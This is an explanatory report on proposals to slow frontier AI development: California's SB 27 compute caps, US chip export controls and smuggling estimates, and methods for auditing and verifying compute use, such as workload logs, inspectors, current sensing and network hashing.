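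**Powers of the state emergency office.** From July 2027, the California Office of Emergency Services could limit the rate of AI progress in other ways. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), it could limit R&D compute, delay or restrict the internal use of models that automate AI research, and require developers to devote a minimum share of compute to reducing risk. The bill does not specify that share. Data Governance Signal notes that the office would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options before imposing a measure. Focal News reports that the office would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter. These reviews could solve the problem of the growing compute stock if the office were willing to keep lowering the percentage.

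Under the bill, developers would publish a monthly "frontier visibility report". It would describe what their frontier models can do, give the results of staff surveys on topics such as how much AI speeds up their work, and show how the company divides its compute among risk mitigation, R&D and serving customers. Since risk mitigation is listed separately from R&D, safety research would presumably fall outside the cap on R&D, at least where a company can tell the two apart.

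**Penalties.** Only the attorney general could enforce the law. A court could order a developer to comply and fine it up to $1 million or an unspecified percentage of its global annual revenue, whichever is higher, per violation per day. There are no criminal penalties. Lifland and colleagues worry that the fines may be too weak. Anthropic spent over $100 million a day on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so a fine of $1 million a day would be a minor expense, and the deterrent will depend on the unspecified percentage of revenue.

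The main provisions would start at different times:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | Legislative session begins in earnest |
| 1 April 2027 | Share cap and waiting period begin |
| July 2027 | Emergency office gains its further powers |
| 1 October 2028 | Independent verification of reports becomes compulsory |

For the first eighteen months, the state would largely have to rely on each company's own account of how it used its chips, because the emergency office would have no power of its own to audit the companies.

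### Arguments over the bill

Becker argues that SB 27 is needed because the race to build more powerful AI "is far outpacing essential safeguards". Lifland and colleagues add that even a modest delay would give governments time to arrange a more durable slowdown and researchers time to work on safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, also endorses the bill but is less enthusiastic about its method. A year earlier he would have opposed endorsing such a bill because he feared the state would carry it out badly or too aggressively. He now thinks the risk is worth taking because AI may be less than a year from improving itself without people.

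Some employees at the affected companies also welcomed the bill. Mowshowitz reports that Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supported it and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind hoped Google would back it. The pseudonymous commentator Roon liked other parts of SB 27 but worried about its fractional compute caps. Mowshowitz also expects opponents to accuse the leading labs of using regulation to protect themselves from competition. He finds this unconvincing because the restrictions would fall on those labs and not on their smaller rivals.

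The most serious technical criticism comes from supporters. Lifland and colleagues object that the cap and the waiting period cover only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. They think methods have probably improved so fast that a new model below that threshold can beat the larger, older models that companies could use under a waiting period of several months. A company could then automate its research with small new models and never have to wait. Such models are cheap for these companies. At the chip prices assumed earlier, a training run just under 10^25 FLOP costs about $22 million, so $1 billion would pay for more than forty.

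The exemption for smaller models could also undermine the share cap. A company might do most of its experiments on models below the threshold and save its capped share for the large runs. If R&D took 64 percent of its compute and final runs took a tenth of that, the final runs would need only about 6 percent of the total, well within a 15 percent cap. Much of the research could probably move to small models, though some could not, because new training methods sometimes need a test at full scale, as Calero observes. The same threshold also helps decide which companies are covered, because spending on models below it doesn't count toward the $1 billion. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption.

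Other companies could also provide a way around the cap. A startup could use a leading developer's newest model for AI research without a waiting period, and the compute would count as service to a customer. Lifland and colleagues worry that the results would get back to the developer. The August proposal's ban on buying AI-generated data would partly prevent this, but a startup could still pass on an idea for a better training method without transferring any data.

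Developers can also manipulate the unit of measurement. SB 27 counts operations and lets each developer choose how to count them. If a company splits its chip time evenly between training with 16-bit numbers and serving customers with 8-bit numbers, at which its chips run twice as fast, R&D takes up half of its chip time but only a third of its operations. Companies with a wide mix of chips can also assign them in whatever way makes R&D look smallest. One remedy, proposed by Dean and Larsen, is to count chip-hours and weight them by the quality of the chip. Calero prefers to add up operations, arguing that chip-hours and spending are easier to game. But the example of 16-bit and 8-bit numbers suggests that a plain count of operations can be manipulated too, unless the law also fixes how to treat different number formats.

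Lifland and colleagues also fear that the bill will be too weak and come too late. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, gives a median date of May 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, a month after the cap would begin, and the others put it later that year. To meet the April date, the legislature would have to pass the bill within three months of starting work, which would be very fast.

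Congress could also block SB 27. Newsweek describes a bipartisan draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, that would override state laws regulating the development of AI models for three years after it took effect. Nobody had formally introduced the draft when Becker presented SB 27, and the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027. In California, however, the outgoing governor, Gavin Newsom, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, both back new rules for AI, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026), though neither has gone as far as promising to sign a cap on compute.

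## Limits on access to chips

Limits on access to chips take effect before training starts, so a developer without chips has no run to hide or lie about. The disadvantage is that the same chips are also used for work that nobody wants to slow.

In 2025, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, designed a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop dangerous training runs by cutting off the hardware. They argue that legal limits on supply would fail without ways to track chips and controls built into the chips themselves. The legal limits take four main forms:

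- Export controls stop sales to particular countries or companies, or require a licence for them. Other buyers are unaffected.
- Production caps limit how many chips factories may make, which reduces the supply for everyone.
- Licences for large clusters or cloud rental let a government decide who may operate many chips together, or rent them from somebody else.
- Moratoria on new data centres leave companies free to buy chips but with fewer places to put them.

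Only export controls have had a large-scale trial.

### What a production cap would do

AI chip production is growing so fast that even a freeze would leave room for much growth. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. That is more than the roughly 20 million that all the leading chip designers sold from 2022 to 2025, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*

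Suppose that a treaty froze world output at 23 million H100-equivalents a year from 2027. Without the treaty, assume that output would keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate that Epoch AI has measured since 2024. Ignoring other chipmakers' output in 2026 and chips that wear out, the world's stock would grow as follows:

| End of year | Stock with output frozen | Stock without a freeze |
|---|---|---|
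| 2026 | 43 million | 43 million |
| 2027 | 66 million | 100 million |
| 2028 | 89 million | 244 million |

The stock would still double in two years. To stop it growing, a cap would have to allow only enough chips to replace the old ones. A worldwide production cap would be harder to evade by smuggling than an export control, because there would be no large legal supply elsewhere to divert. It would also raise the price of chips, and the buyers who could pay most would get them.

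### American controls on China since 2022

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022. President Biden feared that the chips would strengthen China's military and erode the American lead in AI, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The controls have changed many times:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them |
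| October 2023 | Wider controls; from November, they also cover foreign branches of Chinese companies |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips |
| January 2025 | A worldwide licensing system, the "diffusion rule" |
| April 2025 | A licence requirement for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier rules |
| May 2025 | The government stops enforcing the diffusion rule |
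| July 2025 | The United States lets H20 sales resume; China then restricts imports of them |
| December 2025 | President Trump allows sales of the more powerful H200 |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licensing for chips such as the H200 |
| November 2026 | Licences for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies |

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes most of these rules. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the original controls after a year. The requirement for foreign branches began on 17 November 2023, according to the bureau's guidance (2026).

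Some of the changes made little difference in practice, because China received far fewer chips than the Commerce Department approved. From December 2025 to May 2026, companies applied to ship more than 3.4 million advanced chips to China, and the department approved 879,000. But in July an official testified that "very few" had arrived. Reuters later reported that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping them.

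The November 2026 rule covers chip rental. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) explains that a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy a leading Nvidia chip could still rent one in another country. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that foreign data centres supplying Chinese companies with large amounts of compute now have 90 days to obtain a licence. Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though American companies' data centres there are exempt.

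EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) also reports a numerical limit. Unless the agency approves more, covered use at one data centre, or at several linked ones, may not exceed 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. At the 40 percent utilisation assumed earlier, these chips would take 38 days to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, five months to train DeepSeek-R1 and 52 years to train Grok 4. A company might still rent a similar amount at several unconnected sites.

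### Smuggled, rented and home-made chips

**Smuggling.** Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The 90 percent confidence interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

To estimate the figure, Epoch AI first added up the chips that indictments and news investigations described as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up most of that total. Prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, and reporters found far fewer chips at the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, than it had imported. Megaspeed says it complies with the law, and courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. Epoch AI then adjusted the total for false claims and undetected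 smuggling, assuming that the authorities and the press detect about a quarter of smuggling, and arrived at about 530,000.

The other approach multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each sells, and gave about 700,000. The two figures are close, but both depend on guesses about hidden activity. Customs records provide separate evidence. *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

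Tighter rules also made smuggling more profitable. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled compute tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, when the H20 was off the market for several months. China doesn't prohibit the resale of these chips, so dealers there can advertise them openly. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported finding 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces (CNAS 2025).

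**Rental.** Estimates of how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad are much less precise. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* calculates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025 were available to rent. Chinese customers could have used at most that many, and probably used far fewer because they had to compete with other customers. Renting was generally legal until November 2026, more than four years after the first controls.

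**Domestic production.** Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Their combined computing power will equal that of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, does arithmetic about half as fast as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to a chip's processors. Chinese factories make little of it, so Huawei has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Separate controls on chipmaking machines also keep Chinese factories from making circuits as dense as those in Nvidia's chips. The restrictions on memory and machinery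 have helped keep China from replacing the chips it can't buy.

Together, these sources left China with a small share of the world's compute. Epoch AI's figures imply that it had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, while OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million.

### How far Chinese developers fell behind

Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI. The gap ranged from four to fourteen months.

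Estimates for 2026 depend on the choice of tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that aren't public, so developers couldn't prepare for them. V4 Pro nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in mathematics, but on a private test of translating software between programming languages it scored 44 percent, compared with 78 percent for GPT-5.5.

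In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the gap between Chinese and American models might have closed. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on a popular ranking of text models. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 well below the newest leading models at cybersecurity tasks. By November, a group of US senators was citing estimates that Chinese models were six to nine months behind, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gave nine months as the upper end.

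The lag is shorter than one early forecast predicted. CNAS's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) predicted that developers cut off from better chips would stay only two to three years behind, because better algorithms would keep reducing the compute they needed. It also expected training on older, permitted chips to cost about ten times as much by 2027 if the controls worked perfectly. Smuggling, chip rental abroad and sales of the H20 kept the controls from working perfectly.

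A rough calculation also suggests that chips explain only part of the gap. *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, a developer with a seventh of the leader's compute reaches any given size of run later by

ln 7.2 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 1.2 years, or about 15 months.

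The measured lag is half that. A country's total compute is a poor guide to how much one company can use in a single training run. Chinese developers can also catch up by learning from published research, renting compute abroad and training on the outputs of American models.

No one can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls. Chinese developers also have less money to spend on chips, as the six leading companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. However, there is some direct evidence that the controls hurt. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips delayed the training of its next model.

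Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that scarcity probably encouraged many of the compute-saving techniques Chinese developers have since published, and that tighter controls coincided with faster growth in Chinese chipmaking. The timing doesn't prove that the controls caused either the techniques or the growth. If they did encourage better methods, American developers benefited too, because they could read the same papers.

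### From export controls to a general cap

The US government meant the export controls to preserve an American lead and never tried to slow AI as a whole. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the November rule, it said it wanted the rest of the world to adopt American technology, according to *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026). Nvidia could sell other customers the chips it couldn't sell in China, and the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide still doubled every nine months.

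The controls therefore tested whether a government can keep chips from a rival, and they largely succeeded. China ended up with about a tenth of the world's AI compute, and four years of effort haven't given it a domestic substitute on the scale of Nvidia. Enforcement went less well. Smugglers supplied perhaps a third of China's compute, and the American government took years to restrict chip rental. A general cap would face the same evasions, although it might get more help from other governments. The Chinese government had no reason to enforce American rules, whereas a government that signed a treaty would at least have promised to police its own companies.

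The controls are much weaker evidence of how far a general cap would slow progress. Chinese developers were following American leaders who kept improving their models, and the gap remained a matter of months, so over several years Chinese models improved about as fast as American ones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) helps to explain this pattern. As chips and algorithms improve, developers with small budgets can train models that only the biggest spenders could once afford. The same improvements let the biggest spenders train even better models, so they stay ahead. Under a general cap, the leaders would be short of compute too, and nobody could catch up by copying a more advanced competitor. Progress might then slow by more than the Chinese lag suggests.

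### Scarcity and small buyers

It is hard to tell from public figures which Chinese researchers went without chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts all buyers in mainland China as one group. The recipients named in the American licensing data are large companies: Tencent had approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. Neither source lists universities or safety groups separately.

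The smuggling market gives some idea of what a small Chinese laboratory would have faced. Many dealers had only dozens of chips to sell, so a university wouldn't have needed to place a large order. But Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips could cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. At those prices, the 16 H100s that MIRI considers typical of a well-funded university laboratory, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have cost $750,000 to $1 million. A laboratory with a fixed budget could have bought only half to two-thirds as many. Huawei's chips were an alternative, but their less mature software makes it harder to use their full speed.

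American rules have sometimes exempted small buyers, though not Chinese ones. The diffusion rule of January 2025 allowed exports of limited amounts of compute to most countries without individual approval, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The exception excluded countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The main reported exemption in the November 2026 rule is for online shops' and social media companies' recommendation systems, which the Commerce Department considers less dangerous.

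For researchers outside China, export controls may have made chips slightly cheaper or easier to get, because they leave more chips for permitted buyers. A production cap would have the opposite effect, so prices under export controls can't be used to predict prices under a cap. Universities and nonprofits would also be bidding against very large customers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. These companies rent much of it out, including to the leading AI developers.

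Researchers who couldn't get new chips would still benefit from better methods. In 2024, CNAS forecast that better chips and algorithms together would cut the cost of training a model of any given ability about a thousandfold in five years. It also estimated that algorithms alone halve the necessary compute every eight to nine months. At that rate, the compute needs of a laboratory that kept its old chips would fall about 130-fold in five years, and it would wait about seven years for a thousandfold fall. The delay matters most to researchers who need to train models close to the newest ones. Those who only need to run or inspect a capable model can sometimes download one, because companies such as Moonshot AI publish their models' parameters. Running the largest of these models still takes many chips.

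### Moratoria on new data centres

Senator Bernie Sanders is the best-known American advocate of a national moratorium on new AI data centres. Support for it comes partly from worries about AI and partly from local concerns, such as electricity bills and water use. A moratorium is easier to check than a rule about what happens inside a data centre, because construction sites are hard to hide.

A ban on new data centres wouldn't by itself cap compute, because companies could replace the chips in the ones they already have. Nvidia claims its new Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the previous generation, Blackwell. If that held in practice, a data centre full of Blackwell chips could switch to Rubin and get more than five times the computing power without using more electricity. A moratorium meant to limit compute would therefore also have to cover new chips in existing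 data centres.

The main objection is that a moratorium doesn't distinguish between uses. A data centre may train a new model, answer customers' questions, simulate proteins and run safety experiments, and a shortage of space affects them all. The shortage might even affect AI development least. Suppose a company splits its compute evenly between R&D and customers, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025, and then can't add any more. It could raise its R&D compute by 50 percent by halving what it gives customers. It would lose revenue, but might accept that if it expected the next model to be worth more. A university that rents its chips would have no custom ­ers' compute to divert, and could face higher prices as cloud companies ran short of capacity.

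An American moratorium would cover most of the world's AI compute, but companies could respond by building abroad. In November 2026, Trump said his administration would punish companies that moved data centres to other countries, but he gave no details. If it did so during a moratorium, American companies would have few places left to expand, and the pressure on customers and researchers would grow.

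## How a cap would be checked and enforced

A satellite photo of a data centre doesn't show what the chips inside are doing. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) divides the regulator's problem in two: auditors have to confirm that the chips they know about are doing what the company reports, and that the company isn't using other chips as well. Lifland thinks nearly every plan for slowing AI depends on both checks, even a waiting period. A company could obey the waiting period on every chip the auditors watch and run the forbidden model on chips they don't know about.

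Large training runs are the easiest to check. At the speed assumed earlier, a run of 10^27 FLOP finished in three months needs about 320,000 H100s, and the chips alone would draw more than 200 megawatts. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs only about 320 chips for the same three months, so enforcing a low cap requires finding much smaller clusters. An R&D share cap is hard to check for a different reason. Permitted and forbidden work can run on the same chips in the same building, so a company wouldn't need to hide any hardware if it could pass off capabilities research as something else.

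| Cap | What a regulator must establish | Most useful evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-run cap | No run exceeds the limit | Registers of large clusters, power and network records | Undeclared chips |
| R&D share cap | What each job was for | Workload logs, auditors inside the company, staff | Mislabelled or outsourced work |
| Chip-access limit | Who has each chip | Manufacturers' sales records, site inspections | Smuggling and rental through other companies |

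### Verified compute reports

Dean and Larsen have the most detailed scheme for checking an R&D share cap. It has five steps:

1. The company logs every job with its chip-hours, chip type, time and the person or account responsible. For research jobs it also keeps the code and data, and notes which AI agent started the job. For inference it records the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training.
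2. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and the company converts the hours of different chips into one unit.
3. The company estimates how many chips stood idle.
4. It publishes the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve.
5. An outside auditor checks the report.

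Each report would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company doesn't count as capabilities research. A project's chance of selection would be proportional to its compute. If 10 percent of the compute in this category really went to capabilities research, the chance that the sample includes at least one mislabelled project would be 1 − 0.9^30, or 96 percent. If the true figure is 2 percent, the chance falls to 45 percent for one report but reaches 91 percent over four. However, somebody would still have to recognise the project as mislabelled from the company's own description.

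Some compute would be hard to classify. Some customers' contracts forbid an AI company from storing their data, so there would be no transcripts to show whether those customers were doing AI research. Idle chips would also need checking. In Dean and Larsen's example, they make up 7 percent of the total, or 70,000 chips for a company with a million.

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic scheme would withstand a company determined to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even against such a company, though nobody has tested this in practice. If they mean 6 percent of a company's total compute, a company under a 15 percent cap could be using 21 percent. That is two-fifths more than the cap allows, but still far below the 64 percent that their hypothetical company used before the cap. For a company with a million H100-equivalents, the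 extra 6 percent would be 60,000, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about seven weeks. Under a 5 percent cap, the same error would let a company use more than twice the permitted amount, so a strict cap needs better auditing than a loose one.

The scheme also relies on penalties for false reports. Dean and Larsen would first put the reports into the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 already requires, and later into financial disclosures or another channel with real legal liability. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check the figures carefully. It wouldn't stop executives who were willing to lie, or employees who misled them. Labels could also become less accurate without anyone lying, as teams learned which descriptions kept their projects out of the capped category. Westover and Sheffield therefore want a definition that still works when companies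 describe their projects differently, and would spend little effort on jobs that use hardly any compute.

The logs wouldn't show research that a developer bought from a startup or moved to a related company. Dean and Larsen would require each developer to state that it isn't using outside compute to get around the cap, so a developer that was doing so would at least have to make a false statement. An auditor would also need access to contracts and ownership records to check that statement.

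Companies could begin publishing these reports without a new law, and Dean and Larsen hope that a company that could prove it was slowing down would put pressure on the others. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, makes the simpler request that companies publish the training compute of each model, which they already know. That figure would help with a training-run cap but would reveal little about the experiments that use most R&D compute.

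### Auditors and witnesses inside the company

Amodei's plan for pacing AI starts by giving outside evaluators employee-like access. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, proposes a more thorough version called whole-lab inspection. Inspectors would work in offices and data centres, question staff, and have read-only access to internal messages, code, work logs and records of chip use. They would see about as much as the company's head of information security.

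Much of the evidence inspectors would need already exists. According to the essay, AI companies routinely log experiments, and most record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could start with the jobs that use the most compute and have AI agents search the remaining records for possible violations. Searching these records would be especially useful for enforcing an R&D share cap, because researchers' messages may show a job's purpose more clearly than its label does. For example, researchers might log an experiment as a safety test while discussing how much it would speed up training.

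Access alone doesn't give auditors the power to enforce a rule, which was Karpf's objection to evaluators who stay at a company's invitation. To enforce a cap, auditors would need a legal right to enter and see records, and a regulator that acted on their findings.

Employees can also report violations. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief from June 2025, lists four ways to check AI developers: whistleblower protection, audits, software and hardware. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce their restrictions on research, since an important new method might take too few chips for anyone to notice. A company that mislabelled a tenth of its compute would probably have to involve many people, any of whom might report it. This check will weaken as AI agents do more of the research, because a few people could then direct work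 that once took hundreds. Logs that trace each job to the agent that started it would partly make up for this.

### Finding and counting chips

Auditors inside a company can't inspect chips they don't know exist, but a regulator could start tracking new chips at the factory. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Under a proposal from AI Frontiers, the leading chipmakers would hand over detailed production and sales records. Inspectors would compare these with the chips companies declare, and would also check satellite images and electricity consumption.

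Al Ramiah and colleagues propose turning such records into a global registry. Sellers would have to verify their customers' identities, as banks do, and document each chip's movement from the factory to its final owner. Someone would also have to confirm each chip's location after the sale.

Chips sold before the registry began are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police look for them through supply-chain records, power use, informants and challenge inspections (visits the host country has agreed not to refuse, made to suspected sites). Owners would then have to keep all but the smallest clusters in monitored facilities.

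Experience with American export controls suggests that a chip registry would have large gaps. Epoch AI's upper estimate of the compute smuggled into China is more than five times its lower one. Even if the registry missed only 1 percent of the roughly 43 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2026, the missing chips could together complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 67 days. But they would probably be scattered among many owners, and anyone who gathered them in one place would need a building and a power supply that inspectors could find.

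Cloud companies could help check developers that rent their chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that these companies should have legal obligations to support AI regulation. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes one system in which a developer would notify its government before training a highly capable model, and the cloud company would confirm that it had done so before supplying the chips. The board warns that developers could rent in another country instead. Cloud companies would also have to share records to detect a training run split among several of them. The system wouldn't provide an independent check on a developer that owned its data centres.

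### Telling training from inference

Once inspectors know where the chips are, Scher and colleagues would have them first check whether the chips are training new models or running existing ones. Inspectors would initially need continuous physical access, while engineers developed devices that could do more of the monitoring.

One such device measures electric current. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI work. A detector built using only examples of permitted work (idling and inference) flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained training. The test included five ways of disguising training. When hidden training alternated with inference, the detector caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

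These are good results from a small trial. The detector gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, separate detectors on 100,000 chips would give about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so a large system would have to combine their signals. The method also depends on an initial recording that contains only permitted work. Kimpson found that if the operator trains a model during that recording, the detector can later miss hidden training. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording.

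Measurements of electrical current suit a ban on training at a particular site. They would be much less useful for a cap on the share of compute used for R&D, because capabilities research also involves a lot of inference. Running a coding agent probably draws about the same current whether it is working for a customer or for the company's own researchers.

Network monitoring could provide more detail. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from MIRI, describes a system for rivals who expect each other to cheat and spy. Devices on the cables between servers would record the traffic and turn each record into a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if the data is altered. The data would stay with the company. Inspectors would receive only the hashes and later choose records at random, for which the company would have to produce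 matching data. Computers in a sealed room with no outside connection would repeat the work and report only whether it followed the agreed rules.

Random checks catch large violations far more reliably than small ones. If inspectors examine one record in a thousand, they have about a 10 percent chance of detecting a violation that leaves 100 records, and a more than 99 percent chance of detecting one that leaves 5,000. A forbidden training run would probably leave far more than 5,000, provided it took place on monitored chips. The design also needs guards and inspections to make sure nobody adds a cable or replaces a device.

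Cankaya wants a system that uses existing components, takes weeks or months to install and costs less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. Engineers are still far from being able to monitor a leading developer's data centres. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the company's pilot, which combines network monitoring with repeated computation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing equipment on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to defeat that equipment and publishes the results, including the failures.

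### Cryptographic proofs and controls in the chip

Cryptography could eventually replace some of this inspection. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that can prove which model produced an answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a company would first commit to a particular model and could then prove that each response came from it. Such proofs could help enforce a waiting period by showing that the company's researchers were using an older, permitted model. But they wouldn't rule out the company doing other work on other chips.

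The proofs also require a lot of computation. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times the computation needed to produce the answer, so proving every answer would be impractical. If a company had to prove one randomly chosen answer in a thousand, the proofs would add roughly 7 to 10 percent to its inference compute.

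Controls inside the chips could prevent some violations. Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss options such as a built-in limit on the number of operations, a licence the chip needs to keep working, and restrictions on which chips can connect to each other. Restricting connections would suit a training-run cap, since large runs need many chips that exchange data quickly. None of these controls could enforce an R&D share cap by itself, because enforcing one also requires information about what each job is for.

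Chipmakers would have to design the controls and then sell enough new chips to replace the old ones. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reported in 2025 that experts disagreed about whether such controls could work between rival states. Some thought manufacturers could produce them at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while others thought it was impossible.

### Inspection between rivals

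*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) observes that governments are unlikely to sign a strict agreement if they can't tell whether the others are keeping it. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, judged in a December 2026 survey, *Recent work on AI workload verification*, that the technical tools weren't ready. On this view, a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites to make sure they stayed shut. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work. Until then, safety researchers would lose access to their chips even if the treaty allowed their experiments.

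According to an essay in AI Frontiers, a slowdown does not have to wait for new technology. American and Chinese inspectors could work inside each other's leading AI companies, much as American and Russian inspectors visited each other's military bases to count warheads. This would expose trade secrets, but the essay argues that a determined state can already steal them by hacking or by bribing employees.

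The argument is plausible for research methods, which spread quickly anyway, but less convincing for everything else an inspector might see. A spy takes some risk to get part of a company's secrets, while a foreign inspector would be allowed to read its internal messages and perhaps details of military work. Counting warheads also reveals much less than reading a code repository. Governments might accept such inspections in an emergency, but Cankaya's more private system would be easier to accept for years. Another option, from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, is to move the most sensitive work to neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together.

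### Penalties and withdrawal

Al Ramiah and colleagues compare enforcement to taxation. An employer withholds some tax before paying wages, and the tax authority later collects any tax still owed. Similarly, a regulator could refuse to license chips for a forbidden run, or seize chips and fine the operator afterwards. Within one country, it could also go to court to make a company stop.

Cankaya borrows a condition for successful deterrence from computer security:

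chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain from cheating

If a company expects to gain $10 billion from a secret lead and has a 50 percent chance of getting caught, the penalty has to exceed $20 billion to deter it. SB 27's fixed fine of $1 million a day would take more than 50 years to reach that. Courts could add a fine based on revenue, or the regulator could take away the company's access to chips, which might hurt the company more.

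Regulators would also need to tell cheating from malfunction, because a faulty sensor and a deliberate violation can produce the same mismatch. Treating every mismatch as a violation will wreck the agreement with false accusations, but cheats can blame their equipment if the parties excuse them all. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends in a finding of either error or malice.

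No court can reliably compel a powerful state to comply. Scher and colleagues would use sanctions, visa bans and export controls against countries that stayed outside their agreement or broke it, and would disrupt a project to build superintelligence if those measures failed. AI Frontiers suggests similar responses, including sabotage of chip suppliers and cyberattacks on training runs, if the United States or China revoked inspectors' access. Such attacks could start a wider conflict, and a government might carry one out based on mistaken intelligence.

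A country that expelled inspectors would still have the chips on its territory. The chips that China had at the end of 2025 could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about two weeks if engineers could connect them all. In practice it would take longer, but other governments might have only weeks or months to respond. The expulsion would at least warn them, but they would need their own sources to follow what happened next. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor foreign compute without the other country's cooperation.

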